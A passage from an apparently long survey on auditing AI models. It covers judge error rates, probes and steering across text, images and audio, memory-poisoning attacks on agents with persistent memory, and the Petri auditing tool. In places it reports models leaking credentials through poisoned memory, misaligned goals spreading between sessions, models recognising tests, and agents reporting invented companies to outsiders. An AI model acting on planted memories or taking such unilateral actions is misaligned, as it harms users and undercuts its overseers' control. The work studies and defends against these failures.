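Here $q$ is the share of runs flagged, $f$ the false-positive rate and $s$ the share of real cases that the judge catches. In the example, $(0.0517 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.002$, which is correct. But if the auditor believes that $f$ is 4% when it is 5%, the estimate becomes 1.4%, about seven times the true value. Judges' accuracy varied so much between operating systems that an error rate measured on one could easily be off by more than a percentage point on another.

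Requiring a second judge to confirm each flag would help if the two judges made unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates as before, false alarms would fall from 499 to about 25, while 16 of the 20 real cases would still be flagged. However, the judges in CUAAudit seem to share many mistakes. On Windows, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each model answers "done" about half the time, this means they gave the same verdict on 83% of tasks. Given their accuracies, they would agree on only about 60% if their errors were unrelated.

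Under the same assumption, both models were wrong on about 18.5% of tasks. When they agreed, they were therefore wrong about 22% of the time, hardly better than Claude's 25% error rate on its own. Sumyk and Kosovan reasonably suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a task needs more evidence, but agreement gives little reassurance that the answer is right.

The judges' stated confidence might be more useful. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of Windows tasks, but the average squared error between its stated probability and the outcome was 0.091. If it answers "done" whenever the probability is above 50%, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the average could be this low only if most of its wrong verdicts came with probabilities fairly close to 50%. An auditor could send those cases to a person. Stated confidence this accurate would be unusual for a model with that error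 rate, so the result needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

Models that judge audio and video need similar tests. *Omni-UBench* (2026) evaluates models that classify requests in text, images, audio and video as safe or unsafe. It takes the geometric mean of their safety, utility and reliability scores, which limits how much a high score on one can offset a very low score on another.

### The same request in another form

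A model may respond differently to the same request in another form. The table shows how often five of the 11 models that Pan and colleagues tested gave harmful replies to inputs they understood.

| Model | One kind of input | Text with images, video or speech | Text with both visuals and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11% | 21% | 24% |
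| VITA-1.5 | 5% | 37% | 37% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18% | 47% | 60% |

All 11 models gave harmful replies more often to the audio-visual combinations than to a single kind of input. For VITA-1.5, the rate rose sevenfold. However, the single-input column averages text-only, image-only, video-only and audio-only requests, so it is not a text-only baseline.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares text-only prompts with prompts that also include an image. Across eight models, the average rate of harmful replies was 35% for text alone and 31% with an image, but GPT-4o's rate fell from 30% to 9% while Qwen VL Plus's rose from 31% to 47%. In the published example, the wording stays the same and the added image is harmless, so the pair tests the effect of adding an image rather than moving the request into one.

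A model's internal response to a harmful image may depend on the accompanying words. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each unsafe image with two prompts that have the same intent, one explicitly harmful and the other innocently worded. At a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar positions on an axis for general meaning but were clearly separated on an axis for refusal. A refusal probe could therefore give a low reading on a dangerous image because the model is not inclined to refuse it.

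Sycophancy also appears in audio models. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, asked five of them 4,319 audio questions and tried to talk them out of their answers. One measure was the share of initially correct answers that a model changed. Because this could include random changes, they also checked whether the new answer was the one the user had suggested. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, more than 60% of the changes were to the user's suggestion. Most questions about arithmetic and ethics used synthetic speech, but a check on 100 of the arithmetic questions with three human speakers led to the same conclusions.

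The effect of speech can depend on the topic of conversation. In the mental-health study, text and speech gave the same pattern when users discussed bereavement, but different patterns when they discussed self-harm or suicide. An auditor who tested speech only on conversations about bereavement would have concluded that it made no difference.

### Reading an image position in words

Image positions have residual-stream vectors, so the logit lens runs on them. Its results are hard to interpret because of how these models learn. At a text position, training pushes the final vector towards predicting the next word. In the design that Krojer and colleagues describe, the loss covers only the words of the caption:

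$$L = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{caption}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image})$$

This loss only requires the model to make the information at an image position available to later text positions. It doesn't reward the vector at that position for predicting a word. In a model that generates images, the final vector at an image position usually predicts the next image token, which has no dictionary meaning.

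Krojer and colleagues tested the logit lens on 15 vision-language models. On average, it returned a relevant word for only 24% of image positions. It did worst in early layers and much better near the output of some models. The tuned lens, which carried over to Mamba without changes, did not help.

Their alternative, LatentLens, compares the image vector with the vectors of words in ordinary sentences. The researchers ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored the vectors of individual words in context. For a patch showing a church tower, the closest match might be "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". LatentLens returned a relevant word for 68% of positions. The improvement varied by model, with a figure of 86% for Molmo-7B but only 33–35% for two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

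In one example, an image contained the written word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. An auditor who took the logit lens's output as a description of the image would be misled.

The 68% figure is generous because a position counted as interpretable if any of five returned words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the image. The stored captions limit what LatentLens can return, so an auditor investigating a reaction to a particular company's logo should add sentences that mention the company. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words LatentLens finds correspond to anything that affects the model's replies.

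### Steering and probes made from text

Steering directions transfer better than the logit lens. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion directions derived from text at the image positions of Qwen3-VL. On two sets of face photographs, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 and 4.77. If these are natural logarithms, the larger increase multiplies the probability by more than 400. The text directions worked almost as well as directions derived from the images, although the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.25. The result also held in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3.

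Zeng and colleagues tested whether steering directions transfer between text and images in models that generate both. For each of eight concepts, such as happy or sad, they computed one direction from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images. They then steered 20 neutral prompts at various strengths, and a judge compared the results with unsteered outputs. In UniAR's middle layers, text directions were 84% as successful as image directions at steering images, and image directions were 74% as successful as text directions at steering text.

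Transfer between text and images depended on the concept. Averaged over the three models, recovery for emotion was 0.95 both ways. For object size, it was 1.12 from text to images but 0.32 from images to text. Left versus right barely transferred. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the image directions used for comparison were weak even on images, so a value above 1 does not necessarily mean that the text direction is strong.

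A direction can also cause side effects in the new medium. When Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR's images with a direction from English to French, the buildings gained mansard roofs and the people looked more feminine. An auditor might attribute the change in the people to a hidden preference in the model, but steering may only have activated an association.

#### Why a text probe can fire on every image

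Zeng and colleagues found that text and images occupy separate regions of UniAR's activation space. An average happy image is over ten times closer to an average sad image than to an average happy sentence. Yet the direction from sad to happy is similar in both regions, which is why steering can transfer.

A probe with a fixed threshold is more vulnerable. Suppose sad and happy sentences have activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, while sad and happy images have activations $(0,10)$ and $(1,10)$. A probe trained on the sentences might add 0.3 times the second number to the first and label anything above 0.5 as happy. The second number never varies in text, so training does not correct its weight. The images score 3 and 4, and the probe labels both as happy. Subtracting the score of a neutral image, 3.5, gives −0.5 and 0.5, which a threshold of zero separates correctly.

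In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a direction for refusal from harmful and harmless text, then used it to strengthen refusals of unsafe images. At one layer of Gemma 3, the intervention made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Image activations pointed towards refusal regardless of what the image showed.

Their correction is to subtract the average activation for randomly coloured images, which contain no objects, and to steer only if the remainder points towards refusal:

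$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(\langle h - \mu,\ d\rangle\big)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ the average for the coloured images, $d$ the refusal direction and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The tests used 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images and 2,264 pairs of videos and prompts. The table gives refusal rates before and after steering.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | Unsafe videos |
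|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. An auditor who applies a text-trained deception probe to images should therefore run it on neutral images first. The correction needs no labelled examples of deceptive behaviour involving images, which would be difficult to collect.

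Probes can also use layers where different inputs have similar representations. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) selects such representations and trains a classifier on them to detect harmful prompts. It reports 20.44% higher accuracy on image prompts than the strongest alternative.

In audio models, steering directions derived from text may work better than those derived from speech. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that safety steering with speech-derived directions failed in Qwen2-Audio, and it uses text-derived refusal directions instead. It attributes the failure to a fundamental limitation of speech activations, but it bases this broad claim largely on plots of one model's activations, and Yao and colleagues did find directions in audio models that control how readily the models give in to a user.

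Almost all of the models in these studies are transformers, so the results concern a change of input or output, not of layer type. The exception is the hybrid Qwen3.5 9B, on which the text-derived direction worked for both images and video. However, its accuracy on a general test of image understanding fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, while that of the other four models barely fell. D'Incà and colleagues did not compare it with a matched transformer, so it is unclear whether the recurrent layers caused the drop.

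### Sparse autoencoders trained on text

Evidence that text-trained SAEs work on images is much weaker. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) applied an SAE for Gemma, a text model, to PaliGemma 2, which adds image input to Gemma. The features were useful for classifying photographs of objects, food and flowers, but the study calls this work preliminary. The inputs also included some text, so the features may not have come from the images alone.

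*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the strongest 1% of SAE features when LLaVA 1.5 processed the name of an object and a picture of it. The two sets overlapped for most of the objects examined. This suggests that the name and the picture activate some of the same features, but the result is qualitative and does not show that a feature has the same meaning for text and images.

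Researchers can avoid relying on transfer by training SAEs on both text and images. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this with 1.5 billion image and text tokens. To find out whether an auditor who already has a text SAE needs this additional training, researchers could present the same requests as text and as images, then compare the SAE's reconstruction error and active features at text and image positions. They could also plant a behaviour with an image trigger and check whether the relevant feature helps an investigator find it. They could try this on a hybrid using Qwen3.5 9B, which accepts images and has public SAEs.

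## Multi-session tests of agents with persistent memory

Persistent memory usually affects an agent's replies through the entries that the software retrieves for each input. In notation adapted from Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*,

$$y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x,\ r(x, m)),$$

where $x$ is the input, $m$ the stored memory, $r(x, m)$ the part that the software retrieves for this input, $\pi$ the model and $y$ the reply.

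An audit that begins every conversation with an empty memory can try thousands of inputs and still cover only one value of $m$.

### How many memory states an audit needs

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of memory states. The chance that $n$ independent states all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.02$ the right-hand side is 148.3, so the audit needs 149 states. Ten states would give only an 18% chance.

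This assumes that one conversation is enough to reveal the behaviour when the memory makes it possible. If a conversation reveals it only half the time, the audit needs 299 memory states with one conversation each, 199 with two or 154 with five. Building up a memory usually takes far more work than holding another conversation, so it makes sense to hold several conversations in each state.

The states also have to be independent, and snapshots of one agent's history are not, because they share most of their notes. For example, a test might use ten histories with 15 snapshots each, with a correlation of 0.5 between snapshots of the same history. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the 150 snapshots by $1 + 14 \times 0.5 = 8$, which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent states. That would give roughly a one-in-three chance of observing the behaviour.

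### Notes, recurrent states and updated weights

An agent can carry information between sessions in three ways, and they leave an auditor with different things to examine.

| What carries over | What a text-only tool sees | What a white-box tool sees | Whether an earlier probe or SAE stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes and files | Replies, and the notes themselves if the auditor can open the store | Activations for notes in the prompt, none for notes left in storage | Probably, after a check on prompts that contain notes |
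| A recurrent state | Replies only | The complete state, as numbers that are hard to interpret | Uncertain until someone tests it on carried-over states |
| Weights updated during use | Replies only | The old and new weights, and activations from both | Not guaranteed after any update |

Storing memory as text notes does not change the model's weights, so an SAE feature or a probe's direction should keep its meaning. But the notes make prompts longer, and a probe with a threshold set on short prompts may give more false alarms on a prompt containing ten weeks of notes. The auditor should first measure the probe's scores on harmless prompts of that length.

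#### A recurrent state that outlives the session

*StateLinFormer* (2026) describes a navigation model that starts each training batch from the final recurrent state of the previous batch, instead of resetting the state to zero as standard training does. A language model could carry its state from one conversation to the next in the same way.

A recurrent agent's state would stay the same size, and old content would fade. If the forget gate averages 0.999 per token, less than 1% of what was written remains after 5,000 tokens, even if nothing overwrites it. At 0.9999, 61% remains. A difference that small could determine whether an instruction from last week still has an effect.

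Asking the model what it remembers would reveal only part of what its state holds. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), the number of facts models retrieved correctly grew roughly in proportion to their state size. A representative linear-attention model could not reliably copy text from its context after ordinary training, but reproduced long passages accurately after fine-tuning on copying. The fine-tuning may have changed what the model writes to its state as well as how it reads from that state. Even so, a failure to recall something in conversation is poor evidence that the state has lost it.

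A white-box auditor can copy the whole state but needs tools that read it directly. Dictionaries such as Young's were trained on states that started empty, so an auditor would have to check whether they still work on a state that has persisted through many sessions.

#### Weights that change during use

*Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) calls the recurrent state "fast weights" because the model multiplies this matrix by a vector, as it does with its ordinary weights. The name is confusing because a fixed rule rewrites fast weights at every token, and resetting the state erases them. An agent that trains on its own conversations changes its ordinary weights, and those changes affect everything it does afterwards.

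This kind of memory is the hardest to audit. It has no list of entries to read, and updating it can invalidate tools that worked before. Suppose a probe measures deception along the direction $(1, 0)$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.7. If an update turns the model's direction for deception to $(0.6, 0.8)$, the score for the same deceptive reply falls from 1 to 0.6, and the probe no longer raises an alarm.

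No one appears to have published a test of a probe or SAE on a model that updates its weights between sessions. Results from ordinary fine-tuning are a partial guide. SAEs trained on the base version of Dream mostly worked on the instruction-tuned version but did noticeably worse in the deepest layer tested. A sensible precaution is to keep a fixed set of labelled examples, run the probe on them after every update, and refit it when its accuracy drops.

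Saving states also takes much more storage when the memory is in the model's weights. A folder of notes may take a few kilobytes, but a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 149 full copies would fill about 2.4 terabytes. Saving only the changes would take less space if the updates changed only a small part of the model.

### Following a memory as it grows

Almost all multi-session tests use the first kind of memory. Letting an agent work for months of simulated time and counting its mistakes can mislead, because the work may also change over that time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an email agent process 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

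To separate the history from the test, they reset the agent and replay the first 200, 400 or more interactions to build a memory. They then make the memory read-only and give the agent the same 40 test requests at each stage. They also send each request to an agent without memory. They count a violation as memory-induced if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the software retrieved.

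Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied this to eight memory designs, without attacking the agents. They used the Enron mailboxes and two synthetic histories of about 4,000 interactions each, from a medical practice and a university registrar. On the synthetic histories, memory-induced violation rates rose as the memory grew for designs that search widely through old records, reaching 30–50%. A design that favours recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. When the interactions were shuffled, one design with a tree-shaped memory improved a lot, but rates still rose with memory size for several others, so the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

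In one example, a diabetic patient asks an assistant about medication, and the assistant retrieves another diabetic patient's records and includes that patient's details in its reply. Every note in the memory store is accurate. An audit that starts with an empty memory couldn't have produced this failure.

The measure relies heavily on the third condition in the definition, because pairs of runs can meet the first two by chance. If an agent gave unsafe replies 20% of the time regardless of memory, and the two runs were independent, $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of the pairs would meet them. The measure also ignores requests for which memory made the reply safer, so it doesn't give the net effect of memory on safety. One of the two sets of test requests contains only requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot. The other set, chosen at random, gave lower rates with the same upward trend.

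A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which agents keep notes as plain files on the user's computer. The risky note was one the agent had written itself, such as a health-check procedure that exposes credentials. The researchers surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. Violations became more common as they added more of this filler in all seven combinations of model and platform, so an auditor who planted only the risky note would have underestimated the problem. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw, but these rates represent only two and six failures in 20 test tasks.

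### MemEvoBench and the effect of bad feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that starts from a memory already containing misleading entries. Its 108 question-and-answer cases cover 36 types of risk and seven domains, including healthcare, finance and privacy. An entry might record that coffee relieved someone's migraine but omit the medical cautions. In another 83 cases, the agent must carry out a workflow, such as sending an email, in settings adapted from 20 environments in an earlier benchmark. Its memory in these cases holds records of past jobs that seemed to succeed but contained an unsafe step.

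Each case has three rounds of related requests. After each round, the software adds the agent's reply to its memory. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. The table gives the share of unsafe replies, averaged over the nine models.

| Task and feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
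| Questions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

Failure rates on the workflow tasks rose over the three rounds because the later requests were harder, and memory had almost no effect on them. In the control runs, which had no memory, Qwen3-32B failed 78%, 83% and 89% of the tasks. With memory, it failed 77%, 87% and 89%. Qwen3-Next-80B, the only other model with a workflow control, shows the same pattern.

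Memory did affect safety on the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first-round questions without memory and 67% with it. For all three models tested both ways, the gap was widest in the first round, before the agent had stored any of its own replies. So the misleading entries caused most of the harm, and there is little sign that the agent's own replies made it worse. The effect of feedback is clearer because the comparison is between results from the same round. By round 3, feedback had added about 10 percentage points to the unsafe rate on questions and 6 on workflows.

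Xie and colleagues also tried two remedies. Safety instructions reduced the average first-round rate on questions from 76% to 56% but did little for workflows. Giving agents a tool to correct misleading entries worked better and reduced Gemini's first-round rate on questions from 67% to 19%. On questions, however, agents with this tool could also search the web, so it is unclear how much of this reduction came from correcting the memory.

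The high absolute rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because a language model wrote the memories, the researchers reworded the requests to be persuasive, and every case contains a trap. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, since the reported figure of 96.2% comes from a validation set of 50 replies, where accuracy can only be a multiple of 2%.

### Tracing a reply to one memory

Comparing an agent with and without its whole memory shows that the memory matters but not which entry is responsible. Two later systems change one entry at a time.

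#### ConMem

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) tests a memory before the agent stores it. The system generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where the person, time or setting has changed so that using the memory could do harm. A model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge then picks the better reply without being told which one used the memory, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference.

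Suppose the candidate memory is "User wants blunt, short answers", from a conversation about code. It helps with the next coding question (+1), has no effect on a currency conversion (0), and spoils a condolence letter (−1.5). The average is −0.17, so the system rejects the memory. If the judge doesn't account for the letter's tone and scores it 0, the average is +0.33 and the system stores the memory.

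That kind of mistake was common. On 1,079 candidate memories that users had labelled as worth storing or not, ConMem was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for storing everything. It accepted 182 of the 300 memories that users didn't want stored, and rejected only 4 of the 31 whose problem was use in the wrong context. Zhang and colleagues say that ConMem has the highest balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of case equally, but their results give 64.2% for ConMem and 68.0% for MemoryBank, an older method. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Qwen3.8-Max, ConMem reached 70.9%.

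The most useful result for auditors is that accuracy fell to 55.1% without the judge that decides whether the memory caused the difference between two replies. Replies can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the memory, so a paired test that scores only quality will label memories as harmful or helpful at random.

The labels record what users of Chinese chatbots wanted stored, which overlaps with safety but is not the same as it. The conversation histories are synthetic, and the model that wrote them had access to the correct labels. The researchers checked the histories for clues to the labels, but some may remain.

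#### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) looks for the memory that causes a harmful action. In its example, an agent retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

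To collect evidence of this kind, Pan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Restore the agent, its tools and its environment to the moment before an action.
2. Have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any harmful instruction and keep the useful facts.
3. Let the agent finish the task with the original memory and with the rewritten one.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation or rescued a failed task.
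5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each of the four.

Doing this during normal use would be too slow, so they train a smaller model to predict the four results from what is known before the action. The table shows how well the smaller model ranks harmful memories above harmless ones when the agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the share of memories that are harmful.

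| Benchmark | Random ranking | Best prompted model | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| AgentPoison | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| MPBench | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

This is a large improvement, but it still leaves many false alarms. On MPBench, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories are harmful. When DriftGuard is set to flag 10% of the harmless memories, it catches 55% of the harmful ones, so an auditor would receive about 23 correct flags and 96 false ones per 1,000 memories.

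False alarms do less harm when the system rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it. In one test, attacks using memories that stay inactive until a sensitive topic comes up succeeded in 77% of tasks without a defence and 3% with DriftGuard, and the share of tasks completed rose from 12% to 56%. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, and replaying every alternative took roughly 20 times as long.

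Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time can miss the cause of an attack when memories are duplicated. If two notes contain the same false payment address, rewriting either one leaves the other in place, so the attack succeeds both times and the test identifies neither note as a cause. Agents that repeatedly save similar experiences will produce such duplicates even without an attacker.

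The benchmarks also contain planted attacks, each with a harmful instruction that can be removed. The patient records in the medical example are correct notes that the agent used for the wrong person. They contain no harmful instruction, and it's unclear whether DriftGuard would flag them.

### Changes to the audit procedure

#### Saving and restoring

Rollback has to restore the memory as well as the transcript, as the leftover note about a manic episode showed. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for malicious memories, does this by design. It tests whether the agent acts on a stored memory and whether it can forget that memory, and it starts both tests from the same verified copy of the memory store.

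UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes a memory tool for Inspect that can start with chosen files and can be read-only, which is enough to run fixed test requests on a snapshot. The tool keeps its data within a single test case, so to follow an agent through several cases, the auditor has to export the files after each one and load them into the next.

A snapshot should include every place the agent can write to. If only the memory is restored, the workspace may still contain files from a later session, and the test then starts from a state that never existed. In the OpenClaw experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues looked for leaked credentials in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls, because an agent can keep a password out of its reply and still expose it in a file.

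#### Paired runs

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests holding the history and the task fixed and changing one thing. Because replies are random, each version needs many runs. If an agent misbehaves in 30% of runs with a note and 10% without it, the difference is 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 14 points with 16 runs of each version and 5.5 points with 100.

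The auditor also has to decide whether to delete a note from the agent's current memory or replay the agent's history without it. Suppose an agent saves in week 1 that a supplier is reliable, and in week 3 writes a summary that recommends this supplier for all orders. Deleting the first note in week 10 leaves the summary, so the agent's behaviour may not change, and the auditor could conclude that the note was harmless. Replaying the ten weeks without the note would measure its full effect, but each run requires ten weeks of simulated sessions. The replays will also diverge by chance, so the auditor needs several with the note and several without it.

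#### Scoring across sessions

A judge that scores one transcript at a time can miss a failure that spans two. In the health-check example, the first session looks like routine note-taking, and the second looks like following an established procedure. The judge needs both transcripts, the changes to the store between them, and a record of which notes the software retrieved. It could read the changes first, since they are much shorter than months of conversation, and open the full transcripts only where a change seems important.

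The judge should also check that the agent had a real opportunity to misbehave. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports that one model stopped before leaking any data because a tool had returned the words "Task complete", which looked exactly like safe behaviour. In a multi-session test, such an accident could also end every later session early.

#### Reading the store

Auditors can search memory stored as text notes, which they can't do with other kinds of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines each request together with the notes retrieved for it, before the agent replies. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical test and 98% in the university test. Judging from its overall scores, about half of its warnings in the medical test and 60% in the university test were false alarms.

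*MemAudit* (2026) searches the memory store for the cause of harm after someone has observed it, so it can't help with harm that nobody noticed. It can also remove useful memories by mistake, and it may fail when many of the stored memories are bad. Reading the notes works least well when each one looks reasonable, as the payment address did.

Das, Tay and colleagues reported in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026) that a misaligned goal can pass from one session to later ones through memory, and that auditing the memory store makes this less frequent but does not stop it.

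### Simulated histories and prompted misalignment

An auditor who samples 149 states has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 2% of the states being sampled. If a language model wrote those states, the 2% is a share of simulated states only. Real users contradict themselves, correct some notes and ignore others, and change jobs. A behaviour that depends on such a history could be common among real agents and absent from all 149 simulated ones. The Enron mailboxes make the emails more realistic, but the agent and its memory of them are still simulated.

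These tests also compress time. MemEvoBench has three rounds, and even replaying 4,000 interactions in sequence leaves out software updates and model changes. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found that results for one model version did not predict those for the version before or after it. An agent that has run for a year may have notes in its memory written by several model versions, and none of these tests covers that.

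Das and colleagues prompted models to pursue misaligned goals because current models do not generally pursue such goals by themselves. Their experiment therefore shows what could happen to a misaligned goal once an agent has one, but not how often agents acquire one. A model that developed a goal in training might also conceal it better or write about it differently than a model given it in a prompt.

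For these reasons, none of the failure rates can serve as an estimate for agents in use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly says that earlier research on memory attacks and leaks does not establish how common these attacks and leaks are in deployed systems. Better estimates would require memory stores from real agents, with their users' consent, but those stores contain the private details that the tests try to keep agents from revealing.

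## Audits of deployed models and agents

Auditors of released models usually have to work through the developer's interface, and they have no planted behaviour to check their findings against. Petri's record since October 2025 shows how well one text-based tool works on products from several developers.

### The 2025 pilot

When Anthropic released Petri, it ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, many of them from other companies. The tests required no knowledge of the models' internals. GPT-5 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic each served as auditor, producing 555 transcripts per target model. The same five models then judged every transcript, for 2,775 scores per target. Because all the scores come from the same 111 seed instructions, the additional judges made the scoring less noisy but did not widen the audit's coverage.

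Using judges from three developers also reduced the effect of any one judge's bias. GPT-5 rated itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest targets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for unprompted deception of users. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rankings are mainly of historical interest. Anthropic warned that the absolute scores mean little, because many briefs are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored.

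Anthropic also used Petri to look for the causes of a behaviour without examining activations. Some of the audited models reported wrongdoing to outsiders while acting as agents inside invented companies. Anthropic varied the scenario and found that models reported wrongdoing less often when the company's leaders appeared uninvolved or when the agent had a user to report to. Some models tried to report a company for dumping water into the ocean even when the documents described the water as clean. An auditor could run the same experiment on a recurrent or diffusion model that can use tools.

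### Tool calls that fail

Faulty tool calls from two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, complicated the pilot. Anthropic accessed both through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models hosted by other companies. Both models are transformers, so the obstacle was the interface, not an unfamiliar architecture. Running the same weights through another service would help show whether the models or OpenRouter caused the faults.

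Malformed calls can make a safety score too high or too low. An agent that can't open a file can't misuse its contents, so it looks safe. If an agent tries to send an email but the software can't read its call, the agent looks deceptive when it reports that the email was sent. Kimi K2 had one of the pilot's highest scores for deceiving users, and an auditor would need to check its transcripts for such cases before attributing the score to the model's character.

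Even a low error rate matters in a long audit. If a scenario takes ten tool calls and the target gets 5% of its calls wrong, about 40% of transcripts will contain at least one failed call. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 5% will.

The auditor also has to use tools. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts and confused its role with the target's in about 10%. Meridian Labs later simplified the definition of one of the auditor's functions because the interfaces for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok had rejected the original.

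Interfaces also differ in how much of the target's reasoning they return. In the tests reported in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), judges could read Claude Sonnet 4.6's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they sometimes received neither. A model could therefore seem less suspicious of being tested only because the judge could not read the reasoning that expressed its suspicion.

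### From Petri 2.0 to Petri 3.0

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Early versions of Petri made tests easy to recognise. In the messages the auditor wrote as a user, for example, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often as in real human chats.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite before the target receives them. Anthropic also revised the existing briefs and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. Together, the classifier and the revised briefs led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. The new model comparison used two auditors and three judges, for 1,086 scores per target.

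Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after these changes. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among routine material, and some targets missed or ignored them. A lower score could therefore mean that the target never noticed the opportunity. To avoid counting this as good behaviour, a judge could record whether the target had read the relevant file or message.

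Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. It separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently, which makes it easier to connect an unusual system. Anthropic said it gave the project to Meridian Labs so that people would regard the results as neutral. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute had made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

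### What Dish gives up for realism

In a standard audit, the auditor invents the target's system prompt and tools. An add-on called Dish instead runs the target inside a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI) with that agent's own system prompt and tool definitions.

In Dish, unlike in Petri, the auditor cannot write the system prompt, create tools or prefill replies, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. To test the hospital scenario from Petri's sample briefs, the auditor would have to introduce the hospital through messages and file contents, because it could not use the system prompt to tell the target that it is a clinical support system. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* therefore recommends Petri for testing a specific hypothesis and Dish for measuring how a coding agent behaves in its production software.

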